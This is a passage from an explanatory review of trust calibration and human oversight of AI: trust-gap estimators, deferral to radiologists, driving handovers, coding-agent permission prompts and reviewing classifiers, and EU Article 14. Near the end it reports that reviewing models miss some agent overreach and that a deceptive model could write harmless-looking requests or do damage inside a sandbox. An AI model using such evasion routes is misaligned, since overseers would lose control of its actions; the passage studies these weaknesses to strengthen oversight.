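For the person's side, CRiDiT uses subjective logic, which represents an opinion as belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, adding up to 1, with a base rate a. The base rate is the probability assumed in the absence of evidence. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies the same logic to neural networks, gives the reason for the extra terms: an ordinary probability cannot represent missing knowledge. The trust estimate is

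H = b + a · u,

so the base rate matters most when there is little evidence.

CRiDiT counts how often a person has accepted the chatbot's answers (r) and rejected them (s):

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With a base rate of 0.5, H is 0.5 before a person has made any decisions. After six acceptances and two rejections, b is 0.6, u is 0.2 and H is 0.7. Because the counts cover the whole session, each new decision has less effect than the last. A rejection after one acceptance lowers H by 0.17, but after eight acceptances it lowers H by only 0.08. If a person suddenly stops trusting the chatbot late in a session, H will therefore fall slowly.

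At each step, participants also rated the answer's reliability and predictability, their own confidence and how critical the task was. CRiDiT turns these ratings into a second opinion and merges it with the first. Decisions get 84.5% of the weight and ratings 15.5%, so H depends mainly on acceptance. Like other behavioural measures, acceptance can have causes besides trust.

### One session, step by step

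Ding and colleagues tested the loop with 15 people, five each on hiring, financial and legal tasks. A hidden observer sometimes altered a participant's prompt to make the chatbot's answer worse, correct a flaw in it or add an explanation. The table shows the main steps for a participant who did the legal tasks without legal training. The threshold for these tasks was 0.06.

| Step | What happened | M | H | Gap |
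|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session began | 0.925 | 0.658 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Observer introduced a flaw | 0.730 | 0.658 | −0.072 |
| 4 | Participant's trust rose | 0.730 | 0.876 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Observer introduced a second flaw | 0.492 | 0.876 | +0.384 |
| 6 | Participant responded to the flaw | 0.492 | 0.650 | +0.158 |
| 8 | Observer had the chatbot correct its answer | 0.730 | 0.695 | −0.035 |
| 9 | Participant found an inconsistency in the correction | 0.730 | 0.650 | −0.080 |
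| 10 | Participant responded to an explanation | 0.730 | 0.737 | +0.007 |

The order of the updates partly explains the gap of 0.384, which would otherwise suggest serious over-trust. M fell when the observer recorded the flaw, before the participant had seen the answer, while H could change only after the participant had read and rated it. H fell sharply one step later, which suggests that the participant noticed the problem. Ding and colleagues accordingly describe the over-trust at step 5 as transient by construction. A loop that intervened at that moment could usefully warn the participant before they read the answer, but it would be wrong to record the gap as a failure of judgement.

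Steps 8 and 9 show a more serious problem. M rose by 0.238 because the observer had issued a correction. The participant then found an inconsistency in the corrected answer and trusted the chatbot less. The loop classified this as under-trust, although the drop in trust was justified if the participant was right about the inconsistency.

The trace also doesn't entirely follow the published rules. At step 3 the gap was still past the threshold of 0.06, but Ding and colleagues report that it triggered no intervention. They found wrong threshold values in four session logs and recalculated the trust states for their analysis. The second flaw also lowered M more than one further event of maximum severity would, since combining such an event with the first using PCR5 gives an M of about 0.57. The observer could record several events at one step, which may explain the difference.

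### What happened across the 15 sessions

All 15 sessions began in under-trust, before anyone had used the chatbot. The starting M of 0.925 was the underlying model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The starting H came from a questionnaire and ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. To begin within the legal threshold, a participant would have needed to average about 6.2 out of 7 on the questionnaire. Participants averaged 5.0 out of 7 on the questions about their intention to trust the chatbot, so they were not especially distrustful.

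This error matters because the message for under-trust told people that the system performed well and that they could "rely on it to improve efficiency." So the loop's first judgement, based on exam questions that had little to do with the task, called for reassurance.

Of the 144 logged steps, 103 (71.5%) exceeded the threshold. Ding and colleagues set lower thresholds for riskier scenarios so that the loop would intervene more readily, but the riskiest scenario, legal work, had the fewest triggers.

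| Scenario | Threshold | Steps past it | Steps past a threshold of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.08 | 69.4% | 79.6% |
| Financial | 0.07 | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| Legal | 0.06 | 64.0% | 64.0% |

The legal scenario had fewer triggers because its gaps were smaller. A threshold of about 0.04 would have been needed to match the hiring scenario's rate. Fewer triggers could be correct if people judged the chatbot more accurately on legal tasks, but this can't be determined from the logs without an independent measure of the chatbot's reliability. A fixed threshold is hard to interpret until designers know how large a gap the estimates normally produce.

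H did not change after 16 of the 25 events that made the chatbot worse. Ding and colleagues conclude that, more often than not, participants did not register the degradation. Some of the 16 cases may instead be steps at which the software had no new decision to count, because participants could ask a follow-up question rather than accept or reject an answer. Under the formulas, each acceptance raises the part of H based on decisions and each rejection lowers it, so H should almost never stay exactly the same after a decision.

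The same doubt applies to the warnings. When the loop detected over-trust and showed only its standard message, which asked people to verify the output, H stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. The warning had little visible effect, but H also stayed the same on 19 of 29 well-calibrated steps without an added prompt, where the design showed no warning. When the observer also added a prompt that changed the chatbot's answer, H moved on 19 of 21 steps, rising on 14 and falling on five.

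### Why the study cannot show that M follows reliability

Once a session started, the hidden observer supplied all the evidence behind M. For each event, the observer chose which aspect of trustworthiness it affected, whether it was positive or negative, and how severe it was. The observer also introduced the flaws. A drop in M after a flaw therefore showed that the software had correctly processed a negative entry, not that the loop could detect a bad answer.

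M did not change if the chatbot made a mistake that the observer did not record. A participant who noticed the mistake and lost trust would then appear in the log as moving towards under-trust. The loop also couldn't separate the system's faults from the user's, so poor answers to participants' malformed prompts counted against the chatbot.

Corrections narrowed the gap on all six over-trust steps where the observer used them, while explanations that added context narrowed it on only one of four. Ding and colleagues treat this as evidence that corrections suit over-trust better. However, the scoring counts every correction as positive evidence, so M rose all nine times the observer issued one. On three of the six over-trust steps H also rose, so people trusted the chatbot more even though the gap narrowed.

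Raising M may be reasonable for the answer that was just corrected. But the correction gives no reason to expect the next answer to be better, because the model has not changed and the observer had to find the flaw. The observer could ask for a correction only because they already knew what was wrong. Software with that knowledge could flag the answer directly, without comparing M with H.

The observer also chose when to intervene. Eight of the 21 interventions came within two steps of a fall in H, so H might have recovered without them. Ding and colleagues make no claims about users in general because the study had only 15 participants and few events of each kind.

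### The proposed repairs

Ding and colleagues propose five changes. The first is to replace the observer with software that gathers evidence continuously and distinguishes the system's failures from problems in the user's prompt. This is the most important change, because researchers could then introduce known faults, give the software no information about them, and see whether M falls. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) shows one possible source of such evidence, treating violations observed during operation as evidence against a safety claim rather than only as a reason for more uncertainty about it.

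They would also base the starting M on the kind of task, or leave the trust state undefined until there is enough evidence. The second option would have prevented all 15 false starts with almost no downside.

They suggest scaling each trigger's threshold to the usual spread of gaps or to the uncertainty in the estimates. Scaling to the spread could interrupt people unnecessarily. For example, a loop that always acts on the largest 20% of gaps will interrupt people on 20% of steps even if everyone's trust is appropriate. Scaling to the uncertainty seems safer, because the loop would need a larger gap before acting when either estimate was uncertain.

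A larger change is to record where each estimate came from. A gap of 0.3 between estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness could mean that the system got worse, the person became too trusting or one of the estimates is wrong. Ding and colleagues want the loop to compare the underlying evidence and to log interventions separately from their effects. They would also need an outside standard, such as tasks in which participants choose among options of known quality, so that a worse choice can be identified as the participant's error.

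The last proposal is to use corrections for over-trust and explanations for under-trust. The evidence is weak because the gap between trust and trustworthiness closed mainly because of how corrections were scored. Ding and colleagues note that their design has no action that lowers misplaced trust.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested actions of that kind. People answered science questions with an AI assistant. After each question, they learned the right answer and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. The assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8, and reasons supporting its answer when trust was below 5. With a small language model as the assistant, highly trusting people who first disagreed with wrong advice went on to adopt it 42.4% of the time, down from 56.4%. Distrustful people rejected right advice 44.4% of the time, down from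 65.1%.

These figures come from people's choices and known answers, so no scoring rule could produce them automatically. This experiment had no M. Fixed limits on trust can work when an assistant's accuracy is roughly constant, but a rating of 9 might be entirely justified for a better assistant.

The experiment also depended on asking people to rate their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of estimating trust from the history of answers instead. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings. None of the methods scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of moments of very high or low trust that a method detects with the share of its detections that are correct. CRiDiT's H uses different data, but this result is a reason not to assume that software can accurately infer trust from a short record of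 behaviour.

### Cues that appear when over-trust is detected

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, avoided estimating trust on a numerical scale. They infer over-trust from a choice. If a person gives a task to the system although they would do it better themselves, the method flags the choice:

over-trust = (person chooses the system) and (P_man > P_auto),

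where P_man is the person's chance of success and P_auto is the system's. A cue appears if the current choice and at least one of the previous two are flagged, so a single poor choice doesn't trigger it.

The 116 participants in the analysis used a simulated drone to look for potholes, and could rely on its automatic inspection or check each image themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% of the time once a storm began. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's reliability.

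The indicator alone did not significantly change behaviour. People who saw only the indicator checked 15% of images themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm. In another group, who also saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" beside the button whenever the method detected over-trust, the share rose from 17% to 63%. The proportion of this group receiving the message fell from 45% at the tenth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth, as most people changed their behaviour. A warning sign, a sound and a cartoon drone had smaller effects than the written message.

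In the storm, the group with the written message was right on 72% of images, compared with 60% for the group without cues. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, although the written message did significantly improve people's ability to tell potholes from clean road. The 12-point gain is still believable, given how often people checked images themselves. People who did so in the storm were right about 86% of the time, while the drone was right 50% of the time. At the observed rates of checking, the expected accuracy is 73% with the message and 58% without it. With only six images per person in the storm, a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance.

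Okamura and Yamada's result is better evidence for adaptive cues than anything in the CRiDiT logs, because the cue changed a choice that had a measurable effect on the task. But the experimenters set the drone's reliability and assumed, correctly, that people would outperform it in the storm, so the detector did not have to work out when the drone had become unreliable. A real drone would have to estimate its own and the person's chances of success, and a wrong estimate could send cues to people who were right to rely on it.

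### A loop with both sides tested

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, went further by checking each side of the comparison against data. Their participants read distorted characters in images and could leave each image to an AI system. The method, Pred-RC, predicts the chance r that the person will do so, both with and without a display of the AI's confidence. It compares these predictions with the AI's chance of success, p:

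gap = |r − p|.

Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of reading an image correctly. If a person would rely on it 80% of the time without the display and 30% with it, the display reduces the gap between reliance and the AI's chance of being correct from 0.6 to 0.1, so it is worth showing. If the person would rely on the AI about 20% of the time anyway, the method can omit the display.

Fukuchi and Yamada trained the reliance model on 151 people's choices, and it correctly predicted 81.6% of held-out choices. They obtained p by fitting the AI's confidence scores to whether its answers were right, a step that CRiDiT's M lacks. In a test with 52 new participants, decisions about when to use the AI stayed about as good when the method showed fewer confidence displays, but got worse when software left out displays at random.

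The task made both predictions easier than they would often be. The researchers trained the AI on only two of the four kinds of image, so its failures followed a pattern that people and software could learn. They also set its overall accuracy at 50%, which gave participants many errors to learn from. A system with rare, unexplained errors would provide much less data for either prediction.

### Scores that combine trust and trustworthiness

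Some designs do not keep the two sides apart. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, define an analyst's trust in a cybersecurity system as

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U),

where E is how explainable the system is, P is its past performance, U is its uncertainty and the three weights add up to 1. Higher trust then allows the system to act more independently.

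With equal weights and an uncertainty of 0.3, a system with a performance of 0.6 and an explainability of 0.9 gets a trust score of 0.73. One with a performance of 0.9 and an explainability of 0.3 gets 0.63. Using this formula would give more freedom to the system with lower performance because its explainability is higher. Explanations can justify some extra reliance if they help analysts find errors, but that benefit disappears as the system acts more often without an analyst checking it. A single score also cannot show over-trust, because it does not separately estimate what the analyst believes.

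Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, also leave out the person's trust, but they do so because they try to predict which opinion to follow in each case. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that makes a choice based on the details of a case, then uses the resulting reward to adjust its later choices. Theirs estimates the best answer from the features of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI. It marks an opinion as trustworthy if the opinion matches that estimate.

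The method was tested on recorded decisions, including 8,619 diagnoses by endoscopists who had AI support. The endoscopists' final diagnoses were right 84.7% of the time and the AI's 86.6%. The best of three bandit algorithms reached 95.6%, but another reached only 75.4%. The best algorithm also varied by dataset, so a hospital would have to find out which one suited its cases before relying on it.

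The 95.6% figure may be too high for new patients. The diagnoses covered only 504 videos, each appearing about 17 times on average, so the algorithm may have learned some answers from earlier appearances of the same lesion. It also received the correct outcome immediately after every decision. In a clinic, a laboratory result might take days. If the AI became less reliable in the meantime, the algorithm would keep recommending the AI's answers until the first results came back.

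## When to call in a person, and whether the call works

A run-time check prevents harm only if someone corrects the errors it exposes. Calling in a person takes time, and people fix only some of the errors that reach them, so designers need a rule for when a call is worth making.

### The cost of a call

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, and q the chance that the person called in will notice the error and fix it. L is the loss if a wrong output goes through, and c is the cost of the call in the same units. As with a user's own decision to check an output, a call is worthwhile when its average saving exceeds its cost:

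p · q · L > c.

For example, software might fill in customs forms that clerks can check. A wrong form causes 50 minutes of work later, a check takes one minute, and clerks fix 60% of the errors in the forms they check. Calling in a clerk is then worthwhile when the chance of error, p, is above 1 / (0.6 × 50), or about 3.3%. Checking a form with a 5% chance of error saves an average of 1.5 minutes of later work, but at a 2% chance it saves only 0.6 minutes, which is less than the time the check takes.

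The table shows what happens if the clerks fix fewer errors. Its last column assumes a monitor that flags 90% of all wrong forms.

| Errors the clerk fixes (q) | Call when the chance of error is above | Share of all errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.3% | 54% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 20% | 9% |
| 5% | 40% | 4.5% |

Even a very good monitor can leave most errors unfixed if q, the share of flagged errors that people fix, is low. With a q of 30%, a monitor that flags 90% of errors leads to only 27% of them being fixed. A monitor that flags only half of the errors would lead to 30% being fixed if q were 60%. That q is not pessimistic, since participants in the used-car experiment overrode only about 40% of the wrong advice.

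People also spoil some outputs that were right. If h is the chance of this, and a spoiled form costs as much as any other wrong one, the call is worthwhile when

p · q · L − (1 − p) · h · L > c.

With an h of just 2%, the threshold for the customs forms nearly doubles, from 3.3% to 6.5%.

### Why better systems produce worse alarms

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If the system's error rate is e, the share of alarms that are right is

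0.9e / (0.9e + 0.1(1 − e)).

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs, before and after an improvement that removes nine in ten of the system's errors.

| Error rate | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 | 15.5% |
| 0.2% | 18 of 20 | 998 of 9,980 | 1.8% |

The better system produces almost as many alarms as the old one (1,016 instead of 1,160), but nearly all of them are now false. With the customs figures and a q of 60%, each one-minute check used to save 4.7 minutes and now saves about half a minute. Once the error rate falls below about 0.4%, checking the alarms takes more time than it saves. For 15.5% of alarms to be real errors again, the monitor would have to flag only about 1% of correct outputs. A stricter threshold can achieve that, but it usually lets more errors through.

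Alarms can look more reliable in tests than they will be in use if the network makes more errors in the tests. About 24% of the runway monitors' alarms were correct on images where the network had an error rate of 20%. If the monitors flagged the same shares of the network's correct and incorrect outputs when its error rate was 0.2%, only about one alarm in 400 would be correct.

New systems can have the same problem for a different reason. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes software that recommends replacing a pump because its pressure fluctuates. Such systems often raise many false alarms when a plant first installs them. Staff who acted on every alarm would make many unnecessary repairs, but if they learn to ignore the alarms, they may also ignore a real one.

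### Permission prompts and alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alarms after many of them have needed no action. Coding agents allow it to be measured on an unusually large scale, because many of them ask the user for permission before running a command. Each prompt is in effect an alarm with a very low threshold. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" in users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

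Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone does not show inattention, since a careful user would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits, so they do read some requests. But people have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a routine command, so the gap between the two figures does not measure attention alone.

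An experiment with known errors gives a clearer answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one in a permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If L is 50 and c is 1, that fall in q would raise the threshold for a worthwhile call from about 12% to 40%.

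The decline fits alarm fatigue, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue would explain only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting real projects might do better.

Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews commands in "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers blocked six. Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught, so they added little as a second check. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how much harmless work the classifier would have interrupted.

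Prompts also lead people to turn the check off. In the same article, Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let its agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python" without approval, which permits almost anything.

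Both companies now have a second model review most requests, so that fewer reach a person. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can change. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three.

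If those seven denials were all correct and nothing dangerous got through, only about 1% of the 720 prompts needed refusing. Someone who sees three requests can give each one far more time. Neither company has published a test of whether people actually spend that time, and a person who rarely sees a prompt may have forgotten what to look for.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a similar design. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation instead of immediately asking the user. Cursor ran the same test cases repeatedly to see whether the classifier's decisions were consistent. When they weren't, for example when it allowed an action six times and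 blocked it four times, its instructions were usually too vague, and the developers tightened them until the decisions became more consistent.

A reviewing model can also miss problems. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and missed the rest. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do the damage inside the sandbox.

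Among real sessions that had already raised a safety flag, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks could explain some of the gap. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Sessions with repeated blocks therefore go to a human reviewer, and human reviewers performed worse than the classifier in the experiment. However, a user who has seen few prompts that day may be more attentive than a tester who has seen 50.

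### Agents that ask and users who interrupt

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

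Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, with experienced users no longer checking each step but intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions could become more frequent without any increase in attention. Users who approve every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt.

Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and reacting to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. To learn whether users were paying attention, researchers would have to know how many errors users could have stopped and how many they did stop.

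The agent can also call in the person. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by requesting credentials or access (12%) and getting approval for an action (11%).

Claude asked more questions on harder tasks, as it should if its signal for asking is useful. Anthropic acknowledges that this does not show Claude asked at the right moments. An agent could ask more on every hard task and still fail to ask before its worst mistakes. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude's confidence fell by similar amounts during tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. The robot that asked for help had a firmer basis for its questions, because its designers used labelled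 cases to set the threshold for asking.

A question about which approach to take may still hold a person's attention better than a permission prompt, because the user can't just answer "yes" and has to read the options. The high rejection rate for plans is consistent with this, but nobody has compared the two formats using the same errors.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold sends a person the cases on which the system is least confident, even if the person is no better at them. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, criticizes ordinary selective prediction for this, because it has a single "reject" option and no estimate of whether the person will improve the outcome. Learning to defer instead trains a model to choose who decides each case.

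The training data include the correct answer for each case, the system's answer and the person's. A component called the deferral policy, r(x), learns to output 1 if the person should decide case x and 0 if the system should. Training tries to make the average of

(1 − r(x)) · loss(system) + r(x) · [loss(person) + c]

as small as possible. If every error costs L, the best policy defers when

P(person right | x) − P(system right | x) > c / L.

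This restates the earlier cost rule, because the difference in accuracy equals the errors a person would fix minus the right answers they would change to wrong ones. The policy improves on that rule by estimating the difference separately for each kind of case. In the invented examples below, calling a person is worthwhile if their accuracy exceeds the system's by more than three percentage points.

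| Scan | System right | Person right | Threshold of 90% confidence | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely faint bleed | 70% | 65% | Person decides | System decides |
| Earlier brain surgery | 85% | 97% | Person decides | Person decides |
| Calcium in a common place | 93% | 99% | System decides | Person decides |

The threshold wastes the radiologist's time on the first scan and fails to call the radiologist on the third, where a second reading could have helped. Learned deferral avoids both mistakes if its estimates are right. When several people are available, the same method can choose which one to call.

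Those estimates require records of how people decided cases whose answers are now known. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that such records exist and that conditions stay the same after deployment. Its analysis does not cover missing records, people who are unavailable or people whose behaviour changes. The paper also lists over-reliance on imperfect experts, unequal error rates between groups and unclear accountability as risks of deferral in general.

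Deferral is likely to change people's behaviour because it changes their work. A radiologist who used to read a mixture of easy and hard scans may get only hard ones, and may tire sooner or become better at them. Either change makes the old records a poor guide. Judging by their titles, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) address this problem.

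### Screening that sends uncertain scans to radiologists

Breast screening has produced the largest tests of deferral. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one in 100 shows cancer. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested whether AI could read some exams alone and leave the rest to the usual two readers. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their study of 41,469 past exams from 15,522 women.

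The model gave each exam a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty was low, the probability determined whether the woman was recalled for further tests. If it was high, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

| | Two radiologists for every exam | AI with deferral |
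|---|---|---|
| Exams read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI was more reliable on exams that the uncertainty measure classed as certain, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 on the others. Even on the certain exams, it found slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists did (85.4% compared with 88.9%).

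Cancer was slightly less common among the uncertain exams deferred to radiologists (8.6 per 1,000) than among the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000), so radiologists would still rarely see it. The study also reused readings from ordinary screening and therefore assumes that radiologists would read just as well if they saw only the deferred exams. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, so the AI would save less work on their exams.

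Deferral can help even if the AI is less accurate than the radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an earlier German study in which AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, both below the average radiologist's 87.2% and 93.4%. Together they reached 89.8% and 94.4%. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* explains that the system referred exams to a radiologist when its confidence was too low to rule out a suspicious finding. The study used data from about 1.19 million past mammography exams, so it too simulated how people and AI would divide the work.

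Prospective trials have since tested related designs on women as they came in for screening. An abstract posted by France's Institut national du cancer describes one with 31,301 participants, in which AI classified low-risk exams as normal without a human reader and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Their workload fell by 63.6%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. The share of recalled women who had cancer therefore stayed about the same, but more healthy women had to return for tests.

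The Swedish MASAI trial more cautiously kept at least one radiologist on every exam. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI chose between one reader and two. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports a 44% lower workload and 29% more cancers detected, without more false positives. The rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and can reveal what screening missed, was no worse. This is better evidence than the reused readings because the radiologists worked under the new arrangement. In both trials, they also saw the AI's findings while reading, and this support may explain more of the gain in detection than the choice of who read which exams.

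The best division of work depends on which errors matter most. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four arrangements for detecting liver cancer on ultrasound. In the best one, radiologists re-examined the images that AI had marked as clear instead of skipping them as low-risk. This cut their workload by 54.5% with no meaningful loss of sensitivity. Checking the negative results makes sense if missing a cancer is far worse than raising a false alarm.

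### Handover in automated driving

A radiologist can usually take a few more minutes over a deferred scan. A person in a car that drives itself under some conditions may have been looking at a phone when the car signals them to take over. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe handover requires enough awareness of the situation. The driver has to find out how fast the car is going, what is around it and why they need to take over, so q depends heavily on how much warning they get.

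At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 33 metres each second, so a seven-second warning comes 233 metres before the hazard. If the driver spends three seconds looking up, taking the wheel and understanding the road, 133 metres remain, about twice the distance needed for an emergency stop on a dry road. With a five-second warning, 67 metres remain, slightly less than the car needs to stop.

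Drivers react faster when they have less time, but not as well. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning acted sooner than those given seven, but their takeovers were generally worse. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and also found faster takeovers in more urgent situations, and slower ones when drivers had been using a handheld device or looking away from the road.

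A short reaction time is a poor measure of a good takeover, because a driver who grabs the wheel after one second may swerve into a car they haven't seen. Better measures include whether the driver checked the mirrors, how hard they braked, how far they drifted from the lane and how close they came to a collision.

Designers cannot simply make every warning earlier. Roadworks may be on the map minutes ahead, but signs that the car's perception will fail are weaker the earlier the system checks for them. Acting on weak signs causes more false alarms, and drivers who take over unnecessarily several times a day may respond slowly to the next warning.

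A system also needs a fallback in case nobody responds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, points out that stopping can be dangerous, for example when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The same applies to a car in the fast lane of a motorway. The survey recommends switching to the lowest-risk state for the task, which for the car might mean slowing down and moving to the hard shoulder.

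A person can intervene without taking full control. Herrmann gives the example of a self-parking car about to roll onto the unpaved ground around a tree. The driver could pause it, steer it by hand or tell it to turn earlier this time. It would help to know whether the car cannot recognise such ground or has a dirty camera, since a dirty camera could affect everything else it does. Herrmann also recommends that an intervention end by itself, with a clear sign that the automation has resumed, to avoid confusion about who is in control.

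### What an alert has to specify

An alert that reads only "low confidence" leaves a person to work out what is wrong, what to do about it and how soon. To make an alert usable, its designers must specify six things in advance. The table gives invented specifications for the bleed detector and a coding agent.

| | Bleed detector | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The detector may have missed a bleed | The command could delete data or send it outside the project |
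| Signal | Number of the five monitoring networks that disagree | Reviewing model's estimate of the chance of harm |
| Threshold | All five disagree | Estimate above 5%, or any deletion of a database |
| Response | Read the scan again without the detector's result | Refuse, approve or name a safer command |
| Deadline | 15 minutes, then the alert goes to a senior radiologist | None; the command stays blocked until someone answers |
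| Responsible person | Radiologist on duty | Developer who started the session |

Designers can use the cost rule to set the threshold if they have measured q for the people who will respond, at the same time of day and with the same workload. They also have to set a deadline that leaves enough time to respond, and specify what happens when it passes. In the earlier examples, it is safe for the developer not to respond because the command doesn't run until they do. The patient's condition can get worse while nobody looks at the scan, so the system has to send that alert to someone else if the deadline passes.

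Naming a responsible person supports oversight as well as settling blame afterwards. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight does not happen by accident and that organisations have to assign people to it and train them. The person also needs working controls. According to Herrmann, a good interface shows the relevant part of the process, suggests possible steps and makes an intervention quick to start and easy to reverse.

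### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act makes some of these recommendations law for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system.

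As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

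None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. As a medical device, a bleed detector would generally belong to the second group. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

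Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors the overseer must catch, how many false alarms are acceptable or how much warning a person needs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says compliance tests could range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The choice of test matters because a manual permission prompt would do well on a checklist, since it shows the command and lets the user refuse it, even though 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command.

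An experiment would plant known errors in ordinary work and count how many of them the overseers fix. The errors must do no harm if they get through. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text of the prompt and never running the dangerous command. The experiment also needs to be fairly large, because if overseers fixed 60 of 100 independent planted errors, their true fix rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%.
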